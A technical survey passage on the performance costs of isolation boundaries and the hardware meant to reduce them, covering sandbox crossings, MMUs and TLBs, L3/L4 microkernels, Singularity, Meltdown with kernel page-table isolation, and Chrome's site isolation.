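# Hardware support that lowers the cost of isolation, from MMUs to CHERI and memory tagging

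## What isolation costs and which costs hardware can remove

Isolation means keeping a fault or break-in in one part of a system from reaching the rest. An isolation boundary limits what one part can read, change or call in another, and either hardware or software can enforce it. Phones, laptops and servers depend on boundaries between programs, and cloud companies need them to rent one machine to several customers. Boundaries inside a single program are much rarer. *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reviewed 211 research efforts and 61 production systems that divide programs this way and found that the practice is still far from common. Researchers have blamed slow mechanisms, weak guarantees and a lack of tools, and all three probably contribute. Processor makers have spent decades adding hardware to reduce the overhead, with mixed results.

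### An image decoder with and without a boundary

When a web browser shows a picture from an untrusted website, a library called a decoder turns the compressed file into pixels. Most decoders are written in C or C++, which rely on the programmer to check that each write stays inside the memory meant for it. If the programmer misses a check, a crafted file can overwrite neighbouring data, and an attacker who chooses the new data well can run their own code. OSV's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) records a bug in libwebp, the library that decodes WebP images in Chrome, that let a malicious web page write outside the library's buffer.

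Without a boundary, an attacker's code can do whatever the surrounding code can do. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Gmail user who clicks a link to a malicious page hosted on Google's own site-hosting service. An audio or video file on the page exploits a bug in its decoder, and the attacker takes over the code that displays Google's sites for that user. The attacker can then read and send her mail, which is enough to reset her passwords on other sites.

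If the decoder can reach only the compressed file and a buffer for the finished pixels, the exploit still works, but according to Narayan and colleagues the worst a compromised image decoder can do is change how images display. The boundary limits the damage this much because a decoder needs access to very little. A similar boundary around the browser's JavaScript engine would achieve almost nothing, since that engine already controls the whole page.

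Google's rewards for bug reports give a rough price for the protection a sandbox adds. SC Media's *Google beefs up Chrome bug bounty program* reported that in August 2024 the company offered up to $55,000 for running code in a sandboxed Chrome process (one with most of its rights removed) and up to $250,000 for running it in a process without a sandbox. AI tools have since greatly increased the number of reports. In 2026, SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reported that the base reward for a memory bug had dropped to $500, while a full chain of exploits was still worth up to $250,000. The same year, Anthropic reported that the Firefox exploits written by its Claude model worked only in a test setup without the browser's sandbox.

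All this assumes the image goes through the boundary. In a 2023 attack on iPhones, attackers bypassed the sandbox Apple had built for incoming messages. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* suggests they hid the image in a different kind of attachment, which a process outside the sandbox then opened. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a similar flaw in Firefox, where a compromised web-page process could send a wallpaper image to the browser's privileged main process for decoding.

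A protection domain is code together with the fixed set of memory and operations it may use. An ordinary process, meaning a running program with its own memory, is one protection domain; a compartment is a smaller one, such as a single library. A crossing is a transfer of control from one domain to another. The kernel is the privileged core of the operating system, and on most machines only it can change which memory a process may reach. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must be correct for the boundary between domains to hold. For a decoder in its own process, this includes the processor and the kernel. If a compiler enforces the boundary instead, the trusted computing base also includes the compiler, unless a separate tool checks its output.

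### The four costs

A boundary adds time to each crossing and requires time for checks on each memory access. It also keeps the two sides from sharing memory freely, and engineers must do the work of splitting the program.

**Crossings.** A call inside one domain is little more than a jump. A call across a boundary usually involves saving the processor's registers, clearing any that might hold secrets, switching to a separate stack and changing the memory permissions. If the two domains are processes, the kernel has to do the switching, and the processor may afterwards have to refill its TLB, a small cache of recent address look-ups. The direct cost follows from a simple formula:

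share of processor time lost = crossings per second × cycles per crossing ÷ clock rate

On a 3 GHz processor, 10,000 boundary crossings a second at 1,000 cycles each use 0.33% of one core, and a million a second use 33%. At 100 cycles each, a million crossings a second use 3.3%. So a boundary with negligible overhead around a rarely used component can be impractical around a busy one, and making crossings ten times faster allows boundaries in places where they would previously have been too slow.

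Measured call times vary widely. Narayan and colleagues timed calls into a separate process and into a software sandbox, where instructions added by the compiler confine the library to its own region of memory. *Isolation Without Taxation* (Kolosick, Narayan and colleagues, 2021) reports times for several ways of entering a sandbox built on WebAssembly, a portable instruction format with similar memory limits built in. Both sets of times include the call and its return, so they should be used with a rate in calls per second.

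| Boundary | Time per call | Cycles (approx.) | Core time lost at 100,000 calls a second | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process, sleeping until called | 7.4 µs | 29,600 | 74% | Narayan and colleagues |
| Separate process, waiting in a busy loop | 0.47 µs | 1,900 | 4.7% | Narayan and colleagues |
| Software sandbox (Native Client) | 0.22 µs | 880 | 2.2% | Narayan and colleagues |
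| WebAssembly, original crossing code | 1,137 ns | 2,500 | 11% | Kolosick and colleagues |
| WebAssembly, optimized save-and-clear code | 120 ns | 260 | 1.2% | Kolosick and colleagues |
| WebAssembly, crossing as a plain call | 7 ns | 15 | 0.07% | Kolosick and colleagues |

The two groups used different setups, so their rows can't be compared exactly. An unprotected call took 20 ns in the first setup and 1 ns in the second. The 1,137 ns figure is also for an indirect call, which took 56 ns even without a sandbox. The busy loop has more overhead than its timing shows, because it occupies a second core while it waits.

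The last row needed no new hardware. Kolosick and colleagues identified conditions under which sandboxed code makes the saving and clearing unnecessary, such as restoring callee-saved registers and never reading a register it hasn't written. They showed that compiled WebAssembly meets these conditions and wrote a checker that verifies this for each compiled binary.

The formula leaves out the slowdown after a crossing, when code runs slowly because its data is no longer in the caches. Norton (2016), in *Hardware support for compartmentalisation*, cites figures for L4, an operating-system kernel built for fast messages between processes. A minimal message took 121 cycles on an Intel Pentium in the best case, but typically around 200 because of cache effects. The number of cycles per crossing should include this slowdown.

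A software sandbox checks each memory access with extra instructions, which slow the library inside it even when nothing crosses the boundary. Narayan and colleagues put this overhead at roughly 22% for a small JPEG-decoding program. Hardware has its clearest advantage here, because a processor can check permissions during the address look-up it already does.

Font rendering in Firefox shows how the first two costs trade off. Kolosick and colleagues timed a page of text as the browser laid it out ten times:

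| Font library | Time |
|---|---|
| No sandbox | 1,116 ms |
| WebAssembly, original crossings | 8,173 ms |
| WebAssembly, crossings as plain calls | 2,032 ms |
| Simulated ideal hardware: free checks, save-and-clear crossings | 1,563 ms |

Crossings account for about 6,100 of the roughly 7,000 milliseconds that the first sandbox added. The other 900 come from running the library as WebAssembly, which required checks and used a compiler that was still immature. Ideal hardware would remove those 900 milliseconds, but a sandbox with conventional crossings would still add about 450, because the program crosses the boundary constantly. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, held back the sandboxed font library because crossings were slow, and shipped it once they were fast.

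Image decoding has the same problem in a milder form. Firefox calls its JPEG decoder once per row of pixels, so the decoder does little work per crossing when the image is narrow. Decoding the narrowest and simplest images took up to 29.7% longer with the optimized save-and-clear code than with plain calls, and the difference was smaller for wide images. Over 80% of the images on the front pages of 500 leading websites were at most 480 pixels wide.

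**Memory.** Two domains that don't trust each other can't simply pass pointers, so they must copy data or set up a shared region. In a shared region, one domain can change a value after the other has checked it but before the other uses it. Each domain also needs its own stack and working memory, and often its own copy of the code. Narayan and colleagues measured 1.6 MB for each software sandbox and 2.4 MB for each sandbox process. That is little for one decoder, but it adds up if every website gets its own copy of every library. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes processes as "not cheap", especially on Android, where extra ones cause the phone to kill other background apps.

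Ordinary memory protection works on pages, typically of 4 KiB, so protecting a 100-byte key takes a whole page. Norton adds that a page shared by two processes takes up two entries in the TLB. Hardware that protects areas of any size would avoid most of this waste and much of the copying.

Isolating a library takes engineering work, because developers have to choose where to separate it from the program, rewrite the calls between them and decide which returned data to trust. With RLBox, the tool that Narayan and colleagues built for Firefox, this took a bit over two days and about 180 lines of code per library. RLBox generated most of the glue code automatically, but it could not check whether a returned value made sense. For example, if a decoder reports how many bytes it has skipped, the browser must check that number before using it, or a compromised decoder can manipulate the browser's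 own memory writes. The six libraries in the study needed 35 different checks of this kind, all short, and writing them was the hardest part of the job.

Hardware helps least with this fourth cost, the work of checking values that leave the sandbox. It can stop a decoder from writing to the browser's memory, but it can't detect that a width of minus one is invalid. Risk also remains after developers write the checks. The bugs that Mozilla found with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, included an escape from RLBox through a gap in these checks.

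### Memory safety and isolation

Memory safety and isolation are different defenses against the same bugs, which is partly why people often treat them as one thing. A program is memory-safe if it accesses only memory it was given, within bounds and while that memory is still allocated. This stops a maliciously crafted image from taking over the program that decodes it. Isolation limits what an attacker can do once that program has been taken over.

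Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* treats sandboxing and memory-safe languages as alternatives. It lets developers combine at most two of untrustworthy input, a language without memory safety, and high privilege. To handle a PNG image, they can either decode it in a sandboxed process that passes only a plain bitmap to the privileged one, or write the decoder in a memory-safe language. Google's *Supporting Use of Rust in Chromium* (2023) presents the memory-safe language Rust as the simpler option because it needs no messages between processes. Chromium has used a Rust PNG decoder by default since August 2025, as Shnatsel (2026) reports in *Rust PNG crate gets even faster, used by GNOME and Chromium*.

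Memory safety is an alternative to isolation as well as a complement. The Chromium project attributes around 70% of its serious security bugs to memory errors, and argues that fixing them at source now takes fewer resources than adding more processes. Memory safety doesn't address the other 30%, or libraries where the author, or someone who hijacked the author's account, deliberately added malicious code. A memory-safe library can still steal data it has access to, so only isolation protects against malicious libraries.

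The main hardware mechanisms divide along the same line.

| Mechanism | What the processor checks | Memory safety | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page tables | Whether this process may use this page | No: an overflow within the process's own pages succeeds | Yes, between processes |
| Protection keys | Whether the running thread currently has access to this group of pages | No | Yes, within a process, if untrusted code can't change the setting |
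| Memory tags | Whether a small number in the pointer matches one on the memory block | Partly: they catch most errors, but a wrong pointer can match by luck | Little: code under an attacker's control can try other tags |
| Capabilities | Whether the pointer is genuine and the access is within its bounds and rights | Yes for bounds; reuse of freed memory needs extra software | Yes, within a process |

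Capabilities are the only entry that offers a good deal of both, and they also require the deepest changes to the processor and its software.

### Telling whether a boundary is cheap enough

Low overhead in a research paper is not enough to judge an isolation boundary by, because many fast mechanisms never reached users. A better test also considers whether the boundary is on by default or opt-in, and whether it stayed in use despite later pressure, such as new attacks, complaints about speed or a rival with lower overhead.

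Firefox's library sandboxes do fairly well on this test. Narayan and colleagues measured a 3% increase in page-loading time with software sandboxes around six libraries, including the JPEG and PNG decoders. Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing* lists six libraries that Firefox isolates by default on nearly all machines, and the scheme remains in use after the discovery of at least one escape. Mozilla's six differ from those in the study, as they handle fonts, spelling, audio and XML, and none decodes images. Mozilla gives no reason for leaving out the image decoders, but speed is a plausible one, since the WebAssembly sandbox in the released browser was slower than the one in the study and decoders are among a browser's busiest libraries.

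## Memory management units and the process

Nearly every phone, laptop and server keeps its programs apart with a memory management unit (MMU), which translates and checks every memory address a program uses. It is the oldest mechanism in this field and the only one that became universal. The check adds very little overhead. Most of the overhead comes from switching between processes, and much of that turned out to come from software.

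### How the MMU translates an address

A program doesn't know where its data sits in physical memory. It uses virtual addresses, and the MMU converts each one with a page table, which the kernel keeps for every process. Intel's 486, a processor from 1989, makes a compact example. It has 32-bit addresses and 4 KiB pages, and its page table has two levels, as Liedtke (1993), in *Improving IPC by Kernel Design*, explains. A look-up, or page-table walk, goes like this:

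1. The first ten bits of the virtual address select one of 1,024 entries in the first-level table. That entry holds the location of a second-level table.
2. The next ten bits select one of 1,024 entries there. This entry holds the location of a physical page and a few permission bits.
3. The MMU compares the permission bits with the attempted access. One bit controls writing, and another reserves the page for the kernel.
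4. The last twelve bits select a byte within the page.

If the page table entry is empty or its permission bits forbid the access, the processor stops the program and jumps into the kernel. The kernel can then fetch a missing page from disk or end the program.

Each process has its own page table, so two processes can't access each other's memory. A page that appears only in the first process's table has no address in the second. The processor's division into user mode and kernel mode stops a program from editing its table. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the processor won't execute the instruction that selects a page table, and the tables are stored in pages reserved for the kernel.

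Without a translation lookaside buffer (TLB), every memory access on a 486 would need two extra reads to walk the page table, and a current 64-bit processor would need four or five. The TLB is a small cache of recent look-ups that avoids nearly all of these reads. It holds both the translation and the permission bits, so when it already has the page, the processor checks permissions during a look-up it had to do anyway. The 486's TLB has 32 entries, enough for 128 KiB of memory. When the page is missing from the TLB, the walk takes 9 to 13 cycles (Liedtke, 1995, *On µ-Kernel Construction*).

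The first memory management hardware was built to make limited memory easier to use, not for security. The Atlas computer, which the University of Manchester and its industrial partners had running by about 1962, translated addresses so that a program could treat a small, fast core memory and a large, slow magnetic drum as a single store. Programmers no longer had to move data between the two by hand. *Deconstructing Process Isolation* (Aiken, Fähndrich et al., 2006) describes the same history for virtual memory in general, which was first used to extend small memories and only later became the default way to isolate processes. By then the translation hardware already existed, and protection needed only a few more bits per entry.

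### What a switch between processes costs

Suppose one process sends a short message to another. The processor has to enter the kernel, change to the second process's page table and return to user mode. On a 486, the entry instruction takes 71 cycles and the return takes 36. Changing the page table is cheap in itself, at 1 to 10 cycles on most processors that Liedtke examined. The larger cost comes afterwards. The entries in the TLB belong to the old process, so the processor throws them away, and the new process has to walk the page table again for each page it uses. The cost of refilling is the number of pages times the cycles per miss, and Liedtke calculated the range for several processors of the time:

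| Processor | TLB entries | Cycles per miss | Cycles lost per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 486 | 32 | 9–13 | 36–364 |
| Intel Pentium | 96 | 9–13 | 36–1,196 |
| DEC Alpha 21064 | 40 | 20–50 | 80–1,800 |
| MIPS R4000 | 48 | 20–50 | 0 |

A bigger TLB makes ordinary running faster and switching slower, which is why the Pentium does worse here than the 486.

The MIPS processor does not need to discard its TLB entries when it switches processes, because each entry carries an address-space identifier, a small number that shows which process the entry belongs to. The processor ignores entries whose number does not match the running process.

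Intel's processors lacked address-space identifiers until about 2010. Liedtke got much of their benefit in software on a Pentium by using segments, an older x86 feature, to pack several small processes into one page table. He tested this with a program that called a small server process and then accessed all its own pages again. On a 90 MHz Pentium with 64 pages in use, the call and the page accesses took 12.7 µs with an ordinary page-table switch and 3.6 µs with segments.

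Neither trick helps with the data caches. In Liedtke's 1993 measurements, a short message that took 5.2 µs with warm caches could take up to 6.4 µs longer with cold ones.

### Entering the kernel, and FRED

Kernel entry has been especially awkward on x86, the processor family that Intel and AMD make, because x86 has two separate designs for it. In the older design, which device interrupts and page faults still use, the processor consults several tables in memory to find out where to go, saves some registers and switches to a kernel stack. The newer design is an instruction for system calls (a program's requests to the kernel) that reads no tables and leaves software to switch stacks. x86.lol (2019) timed an empty system call at about 70 cycles round trip, roughly a tenth of the time the older design takes. That figure covers only the hardware's part, and the defences against Meltdown, a flaw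 disclosed in 2018, add to the time.

The Linux Plumbers Conference talk *Flexible Return and Exception Delivery (FRED)* described the two as "conflicting designs that interact poorly". For example, an interrupt can arrive after a system call has switched the processor to kernel mode but before the kernel has switched to its own stack. Kernels need special code to handle such cases, and mistakes in that code have let attackers take over machines.

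FRED, short for Flexible Return and Event Delivery, replaces both designs with one. System calls, interrupts and faults all go to a single entry point. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Flexible Return and Event Delivery (FRED)*, the processor saves the program's complete state and sets up the kernel's in one step, and matching return instructions reverse it. *FRED*, a design document for the Xen hypervisor, says the original motive was speed, because reading and parsing the old tables was a bottleneck. The designers then also fixed flaws that had accumulated over forty years.

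In October 2025, AMD and Intel jointly announced that FRED was final as a standard x86 feature (AMD, 2025). Intel's Panther Lake laptop processors, on sale since early 2026, include it. Linux had supported FRED for some time but left it off by default because nobody outside the manufacturers could test it on real hardware. In March 2026, Intel engineer Anvin submitted the patch series *x86/fred* to turn it on by default.

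FRED's effect on speed is less clear. HWCooling's *Performance boost for Intel CPUs* summarizes tests by the website Phoronix, in which FRED sped up the SQLite database by 3–4%, PostgreSQL by up to 48% and a disk benchmark by up to 79%. Browsers and games hardly changed. Kernel developers expected faster interrupts and page faults, but the disk result puzzled them. Axboe (2026) pointed out on the kernel mailing list that the slower run had used far less than a full processor core, so faster kernel entry shouldn't have nearly doubled its speed. He wondered whether power-saving was interfering. Until someone explains the larger numbers, it seems safer to expect gains of a few percent for most programs that use the kernel heavily.

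### Liedtke's microkernels

In the 1980s and 1990s, many researchers wanted to divide the operating system itself into processes. A microkernel keeps only the essentials in kernel mode, such as address spaces and message passing, and runs drivers and file systems as ordinary processes, so a crash in the disk driver doesn't bring down the machine. But drivers and file systems exchange messages often, so the system's speed depends heavily on how long each message takes. In Mach, the best-known microkernel, a short message took over 100 µs on a 50 MHz 486, and many people concluded that the design was inherently slow. Heiser and Elphinstone (2016), looking back on two decades of this work, recall arguments that the microkernel structure itself might be the cause.

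Jochen Liedtke, at Germany's national research centre for computer science, began by calculating the minimum time the hardware needed to send an empty message. The shortest possible sequence was 20 instructions and took 127 cycles, 107 of them for entering and leaving the kernel. At least five TLB misses, at 9 cycles each, brought the total to 172 cycles, or about 3.5 µs. He set a target of 350 cycles for a short message in his own microkernel, L3, and reached 250.

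Liedtke timed both systems on the same machine:

| Message size | L3 | Mach | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bytes | 5.2 µs | 115 µs | 22 |
| 128 bytes | 9.8 µs | 180 µs | 18 |
| 512 bytes | 18.1 µs | 214 µs | 12 |
| 4,096 bytes | 115.6 µs | 460 µs | 4 |

L3 combined several techniques to make messages between processes fast. It passed very short messages in the processor's registers, and without that an 8-byte message would have taken 49% longer. It also combined sending a request and waiting for the answer into one system call. For longer messages, most kernels copied the data twice, first into the kernel and then out to the receiver. L3 copied the data once, by briefly making the receiver's memory visible to the kernel inside the sender's address space. This required changing only a couple of page-table entries. Without the temporary mapping, a 4 KiB message would have taken more than two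 and a half times as long.

At 50 MHz, Mach's 115 µs is 5,750 cycles. The hardware accounted for about 172 of them, or 3%, and Mach itself accounted for the rest. A trivial system call took 900 cycles in Mach and between 123 and 180 in L3, compared with a hardware minimum of 107.

One objection was that programs under Mach also waited longer for memory, even outside the message path. Chen and Bershad had measured this in 1993 by comparing Mach with Ultrix, a conventional Unix system. Liedtke reanalyzed their figures and argued that nearly all the extra waiting came from Mach's own code and data filling the cache. He inferred this by ruling out the other components, partly by assuming that Mach's Unix server behaved like the equivalent code in Ultrix, so it is weaker evidence than his timings. It is consistent with L3's small size, though, since the code and data for a short message took up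 only 592 bytes of the 486's 8 KiB cache.

Mach sends messages through ports, a layer of indirection that L3 lacked, but this indirection accounts for little of the 110 µs gap in message time between them. When Liedtke added a simple version of ports to L3, without Mach's buffering, each message took 0.6 µs longer.

To make L3 fast, Liedtke wrote the critical code by hand for one particular processor, and he argued that a fast microkernel could not be portable. Moving the kernel from the 486 to the Pentium required changes to about half of its modules, even though the Pentium runs the same programs. He took the same approach with his next kernel, L4, and *Achieved IPC performance (still the foundation for extensibility)* (Liedtke, 1997) reported a direct overhead of only 45 cycles per message on the Alpha.

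Once the software was this lean, hardware improvements began to matter. The 172-cycle minimum made up 3% of a Mach message but more than two thirds of an L3 message. Liedtke estimated that a 486 with address-space identifiers and without the segment checks that slowed kernel entry would have halved L3's message time to 2.5 µs. The same changes would have cut Mach's time by about 2%.

### Singularity: switching the hardware on in stages

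The MMU and switches into kernel mode slow down messages between processes. Singularity, an experimental operating system from Microsoft Research, avoided both by relying on type-safe languages such as Sing#, a variant of C#. Code in these languages cannot invent a pointer or follow one outside the object it belongs to. The compiler proves this where it can and otherwise inserts run-time checks. Because a process can't form a pointer to another's memory, the MMU isn't needed to keep processes apart. All processes can therefore share one address space and run in kernel mode, and a system call becomes an ordinary procedure call. A process can send a message by handing over a pointer, because the compiler makes sure that the sender never uses it again.

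Singularity could also turn hardware protection back on one piece at a time, which let Aiken and colleagues compare the two kinds of isolation on the same system and machine, a 1.8 GHz AMD Athlon 64. Their first workload compiled the 165,000-line Singularity kernel in a single process with little communication. The second read 50,000 files, and each read involved the application, the file system and the disk driver, all in separate processes.

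| Hardware protection in use | Compiler | File reads |
|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline |
| Page tables on, one shared address space | about 2.5% slower | 6.3% slower |
| Application in its own address space, still in kernel mode | about 2.5% slower | 18.9% slower |
| Application in its own address space and in user mode, much like Windows or Linux | about 2.5% slower | 33.0% slower |
| Every process in its own address space and in user mode, as in a microkernel | about 2.5% slower | 37.7% slower |

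The compiler's overhead came almost entirely from TLB misses, which occurred about once every 1,080 instructions. Adding more boundaries made no difference because the compiler hardly ever crossed them. The file reads crossed them constantly, and the Athlon had to empty its TLB at each switch, so giving the application its own address space increased the cache misses caused by TLB refills almost sixfold. Moving the application to user mode then added about 12% more instructions.

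Aiken and colleagues also timed individual operations. User mode lengthened a simple system call from 80 cycles to 304. Turning on page tables lengthened the allocation of a page of memory from 385 cycles to 1,876, because the kernel now had to find and map a physical page for each virtual one. Creating a process took about 388,000 cycles with no hardware protection and 831,000 in the configuration that resembles Windows or Linux. A sixth configuration gave every process its own address space but ran them all in kernel mode. Creating a process was 14% slower there than when only the application was isolated, and looking up a service by name was 18% slower, but the other small operations barely changed. Full protection slowed messages the most. A one-byte message sent to another process and back took 1,041 cycles with no hardware protection and about ten times as long between fully isolated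 processes, where the kernel had to copy the data. With 32 KB messages, full isolation made the round trip take about 25 times as long.

Software isolation also has overhead. When both workloads were compiled without the run-time checks, the compiler needed 4.5% fewer cycles and the file reads 4.7% fewer. Hardware isolation therefore added less overhead than software isolation for the compiler, but far more for the file reads. Every configuration in the table kept the run-time checks on, so the table's percentages are in addition to the overhead of those checks.

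The Singularity group did not recommend dropping hardware protection altogether. Singularity's isolation depends on a large optimizing compiler, a garbage collector (which frees unused memory) and some unchecked code in the language runtime. A bug in any of these could let one process access another's memory, and page tables would catch some of those failures.

Gernot Heiser, one of the leading developers of L4 kernels, replied in March 2008 on his blog, microkerneldude. He argued that language-based protection replaces a large overhead that a program incurs rarely with a small one that it incurs all the time. A program on L4 doesn't have this constant overhead. He took the 4.7% as a lower limit because the garbage collector was probably still running during that test, and the compiler probably hadn't applied all the further optimizations that become possible without the checks.

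Heiser's other complaint was that Microsoft had compared Singularity with Windows, Linux and FreeBSD, none of which is built for fast messages. On similar AMD processors, L4 needed 230 cycles to send up to 24 bytes to another process with full hardware protection, while Singularity needed 803 cycles to send one byte with none. He concluded that L4 was about three times faster on the test that should have suited Singularity best. The comparison also used x86, which he considered the worst architecture for L4 because it emptied its TLB at every process switch.

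That comparison may be too generous to L4. Heiser took the 803 cycles from a "ping/pong" test, which suggests a message and its reply. If the L4 figure covers only one direction, L4's lead falls to less than a factor of two. Nobody in this exchange ran the file-reading workload on L4 either. But Heiser's figures weaken the case for treating 33% and 37.7% as the general overhead of hardware isolation. Singularity's fully isolated processes took around 10,000 cycles to exchange one byte, while L4 would have needed about 460, even counting both directions. Singularity's developers had built the hardware-protected path as an option in a system designed to avoid it, and much of the overhead they measured probably came from their own message code, as it had with Mach.

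### Why the process won and stayed large

Language-based isolation requires every program to be written in a safe language. Singularity could not run existing C and C++ code unmodified, which in 2006 meant nearly all commercial software. MMU-based isolation works regardless of what language a program is in or who compiled it, so the compiler stays out of the trusted computing base. Developers didn't have to change their programs, and machines already had MMUs for managing memory, so this boundary required less new hardware and rewriting than most others. A program that mostly computes loses only a few percent of its performance.

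The same mechanism works poorly for anything smaller than a program. Aiken and colleagues cite measurements of Java programs in which most objects averaged well under 50 bytes, a tiny fraction of a page. The time needed to send messages between processes was a bigger obstacle. On their Athlon, Linux took 5,797 cycles to send one byte to another process and back. At 10,000 exchanges a second, that uses about 3% of the processor, and at 100,000 it uses 32%. With L4's message times, 100,000 exchanges a second would have used about 3%, but L4 achieved those times with the kind of processor-specific design that portable systems like Linux avoid.

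Developers responded by leaving boundaries out, loading plug-ins directly into the programs that used them and drivers directly into the kernel. Aiken and colleagues cite a finding that faulty drivers caused 85% of diagnosed Windows crashes. Developers also removed some existing boundaries. *In-Kernel Servers on Mach 3.0* describes a way to move Mach's operating-system servers back into the kernel's address space, which made calls to them about three times faster but gave up the protection that had justified separating them.

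## Meltdown, kernel page-table isolation and site isolation in Chrome

By 2017, nearly every operating system enforced the decades-old boundary between programs and the kernel in the same way, with little overhead. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, an attack that let an ordinary program read kernel memory on most Intel processors then in use. The fix slowed every entry into the kernel. A related attack, Spectre, led browser makers to run websites in separate processes, which uses more memory. Vendors kept both boundaries and accepted the overhead on most machines.

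### How Meltdown read forbidden memory

Fetching data from main memory can take hundreds of cycles, so a modern processor works on later instructions in the meantime. When it reaches a branch whose condition it can't evaluate yet, it predicts the outcome from earlier runs and continues along that path, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, or an earlier instruction turns out to be illegal, the processor discards the results, and the program's registers and memory look as if the extra instructions had never run. But the data those instructions fetched stays in the cache. A program can detect this because cached data takes less time to read. A leak through timing or another physical effect is called a side channel.

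Meltdown also depended on the kernel having entries in every process's page table, which let the processor enter the kernel without changing tables. Only a permission bit in each entry, which reserved the page for kernel mode, kept programs from accessing this memory. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) report in *Meltdown* that Linux and macOS mapped all of physical memory this way, and Windows mapped a large part of it.

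On vulnerable processors, that bit took effect too late. The processor raised an error only when it finalized the illegal read, and until then later instructions could use the forbidden value. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker sets aside an array of 256 pages, one for each possible value of a byte, and makes sure that none of it is in the cache.
2. The attacker's program reads a byte from a kernel address, which is illegal.
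3. Before raising the error, the processor runs the next instructions, which multiply the byte by 4,096 and read the array at that position. If the byte is 84, part of page 84 enters the cache.
4. The processor raises the error and discards the byte. The attacker's program catches the error, or makes the illegal read in a child process that can safely crash.
5. The program times a read from each of the 256 pages. The fast one reveals the byte.

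Timing 256 pages takes much longer than the illegal read, so Lipp and colleagues sped up the attack by leaking one bit at a time, and copied out memory at up to 503 KB a second. The attack needed no bug in the operating system, and it also worked from inside containers, which cloud companies use to run several customers' programs on one kernel. Gruss, Hansen and Gregg (2018) explain in *Kernel Isolation* that AMD's processors also check permissions late, but don't let later instructions use the forbidden data.

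### Two page tables for every process

The fix for Meltdown removes most of the kernel from the page table that programs run with. Each process gets two page tables. Kernel mode uses one that maps everything, and the program uses one that maps only its own pages and the small part of the kernel that an x86 processor needs to enter kernel mode. Every system call, interrupt and page fault now switches page tables on entry to the kernel and again on exit. Linux calls this kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), and Windows and macOS have their own versions.

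Researchers had published the design for kernel page-table isolation, under the name KAISER, before they knew about Meltdown. LWN reports that they wanted to stop programs from finding out where the kernel is in memory. Their prototype did not handle some difficult cases, which the Linux developers then had to address, such as an interrupt that arrives after the kernel has switched to the program's page table but before it has left kernel mode.

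Without address-space identifiers, the processor would have had to refill its TLB after every system call. Intel's version, process-context identifiers (PCIDs), avoids most of these refills. Intel's chips had included PCIDs since 2010, according to The Register's *Meltdown, Spectre bug patch slowdown gets real* (2018). Their original use was to speed up switches between processes, and Linux had only just begun to support them when Meltdown became public.

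Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, measured the slowdown with a benchmark that varied the rate of system calls and the amount of memory in use. He published the results in *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions* (2018) and in the article he wrote with Gruss and Hansen.

| Workload | System calls per second per CPU | Slowdown | Slowdown with PCIDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark using 100 MB of memory | 5,000 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
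| Benchmark at the rate of Netflix's database services | 50,000 | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| MySQL database on 8 CPUs | 75,000 | 5% | – |
| Application under a stress test | 210,000 | 25% | – |
| Benchmark making almost nothing but system calls | over 10 million | over 800% | – |

At 50,000 calls a second, a 2.6% slowdown is about 1,600 extra cycles per call on a 3 GHz processor, and PCIDs reduce it to about 660. The overhead per call isn't constant. It is 12,600 cycles in the first row, because overhead jumped suddenly at around that row's call rate. Gregg suspected that the extra page tables were pushing the program's data out of the cache, but he didn't think this could explain the whole jump. His benchmark also predicted a loss of less than 12% for the stress test, half of what he measured. That application was probably more sensitive to TLB refills.

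Larger pages, which need fewer TLB entries, turned the 2.1% loss into a 3% gain. Servers could have used larger pages before KPTI too, so that comparison understates KPTI's overhead.

Most services lost far less performance than those at the bottom of the table. Gregg expected Netflix's systems to slow by between 0.1% and 6%, and by less than 2% after tuning. Datadog's *The Meltdown/Spectre Saga* reports an average increase of under 1% of total processor time across the machines the company monitors. MariaDB's *MyISAM and KPTI* describes a heavy slowdown when the database scanned tables stored in the old MyISAM format, but none with a newer format, and advises changing the format.

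Intel fixed Meltdown in the hardware of later processors, and Linux leaves page-table isolation off by default on those. The overhead therefore disappears as people replace their machines.

### Why Spectre needed process boundaries

Spectre, disclosed at the same time, makes code that is allowed to read a secret do so speculatively when the program's own logic would have prevented it, without breaking a permission check. Suppose a web page's JavaScript reads item *i* of a list. The browser's compiled code first checks that *i* is within the list. A malicious page runs this code many times with valid numbers, so that the processor predicts that the check will pass, and then supplies a huge number. The processor reads far outside the list before the check finishes, and the value leaves a trace in the cache.

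KPTI can't stop this, because the browser process is allowed to read all of its own memory. The same problem affects software isolation in general, because speculative execution can bypass run-time checks like Singularity's.

In 2018, browsers often ran several websites in one process. A malicious page could embed a frame from a site where the user was logged in, and the private data would arrive in memory that the page could read through Spectre. Browser makers first tried two fixes that left the processes as they were. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, explain why Google's Chrome team gave up on both:

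- **Less precise clocks.** Browsers rounded their timers to between 20 microseconds and 1 millisecond and disabled SharedArrayBuffer, a way to share memory between threads that also works as a precise clock. But attackers can build other clocks, or amplify the timing difference until a coarse clock shows it. Disabling the feature also disrupted legitimate web applications, including AutoCAD.
- **Compiler defences.** Extra instructions in compiled JavaScript blocked some speculative reads. They slowed certain workloads by up to 15% and couldn't cover every variant of the attack.

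The third option was to assume that a page can read everything in its process and keep other sites' data out of that process. Mozilla came to the same view. The Hacker News (2021) reported that Mozilla engineer Anny Gakhokidze called process separation the only way to get the necessary protection.

### The overhead of one process per site

Reis (2018) announced in *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* that Chrome 67 had turned on site isolation for desktop users. Each process handles pages from only one site, and an embedded frame from another site gets its own process. The browser also withholds other sites' HTML, XML and JSON files from a page's process when it can confirm the file type, unless the server allows the page to read them. It still lets images and scripts through because pages routinely load them from other sites.

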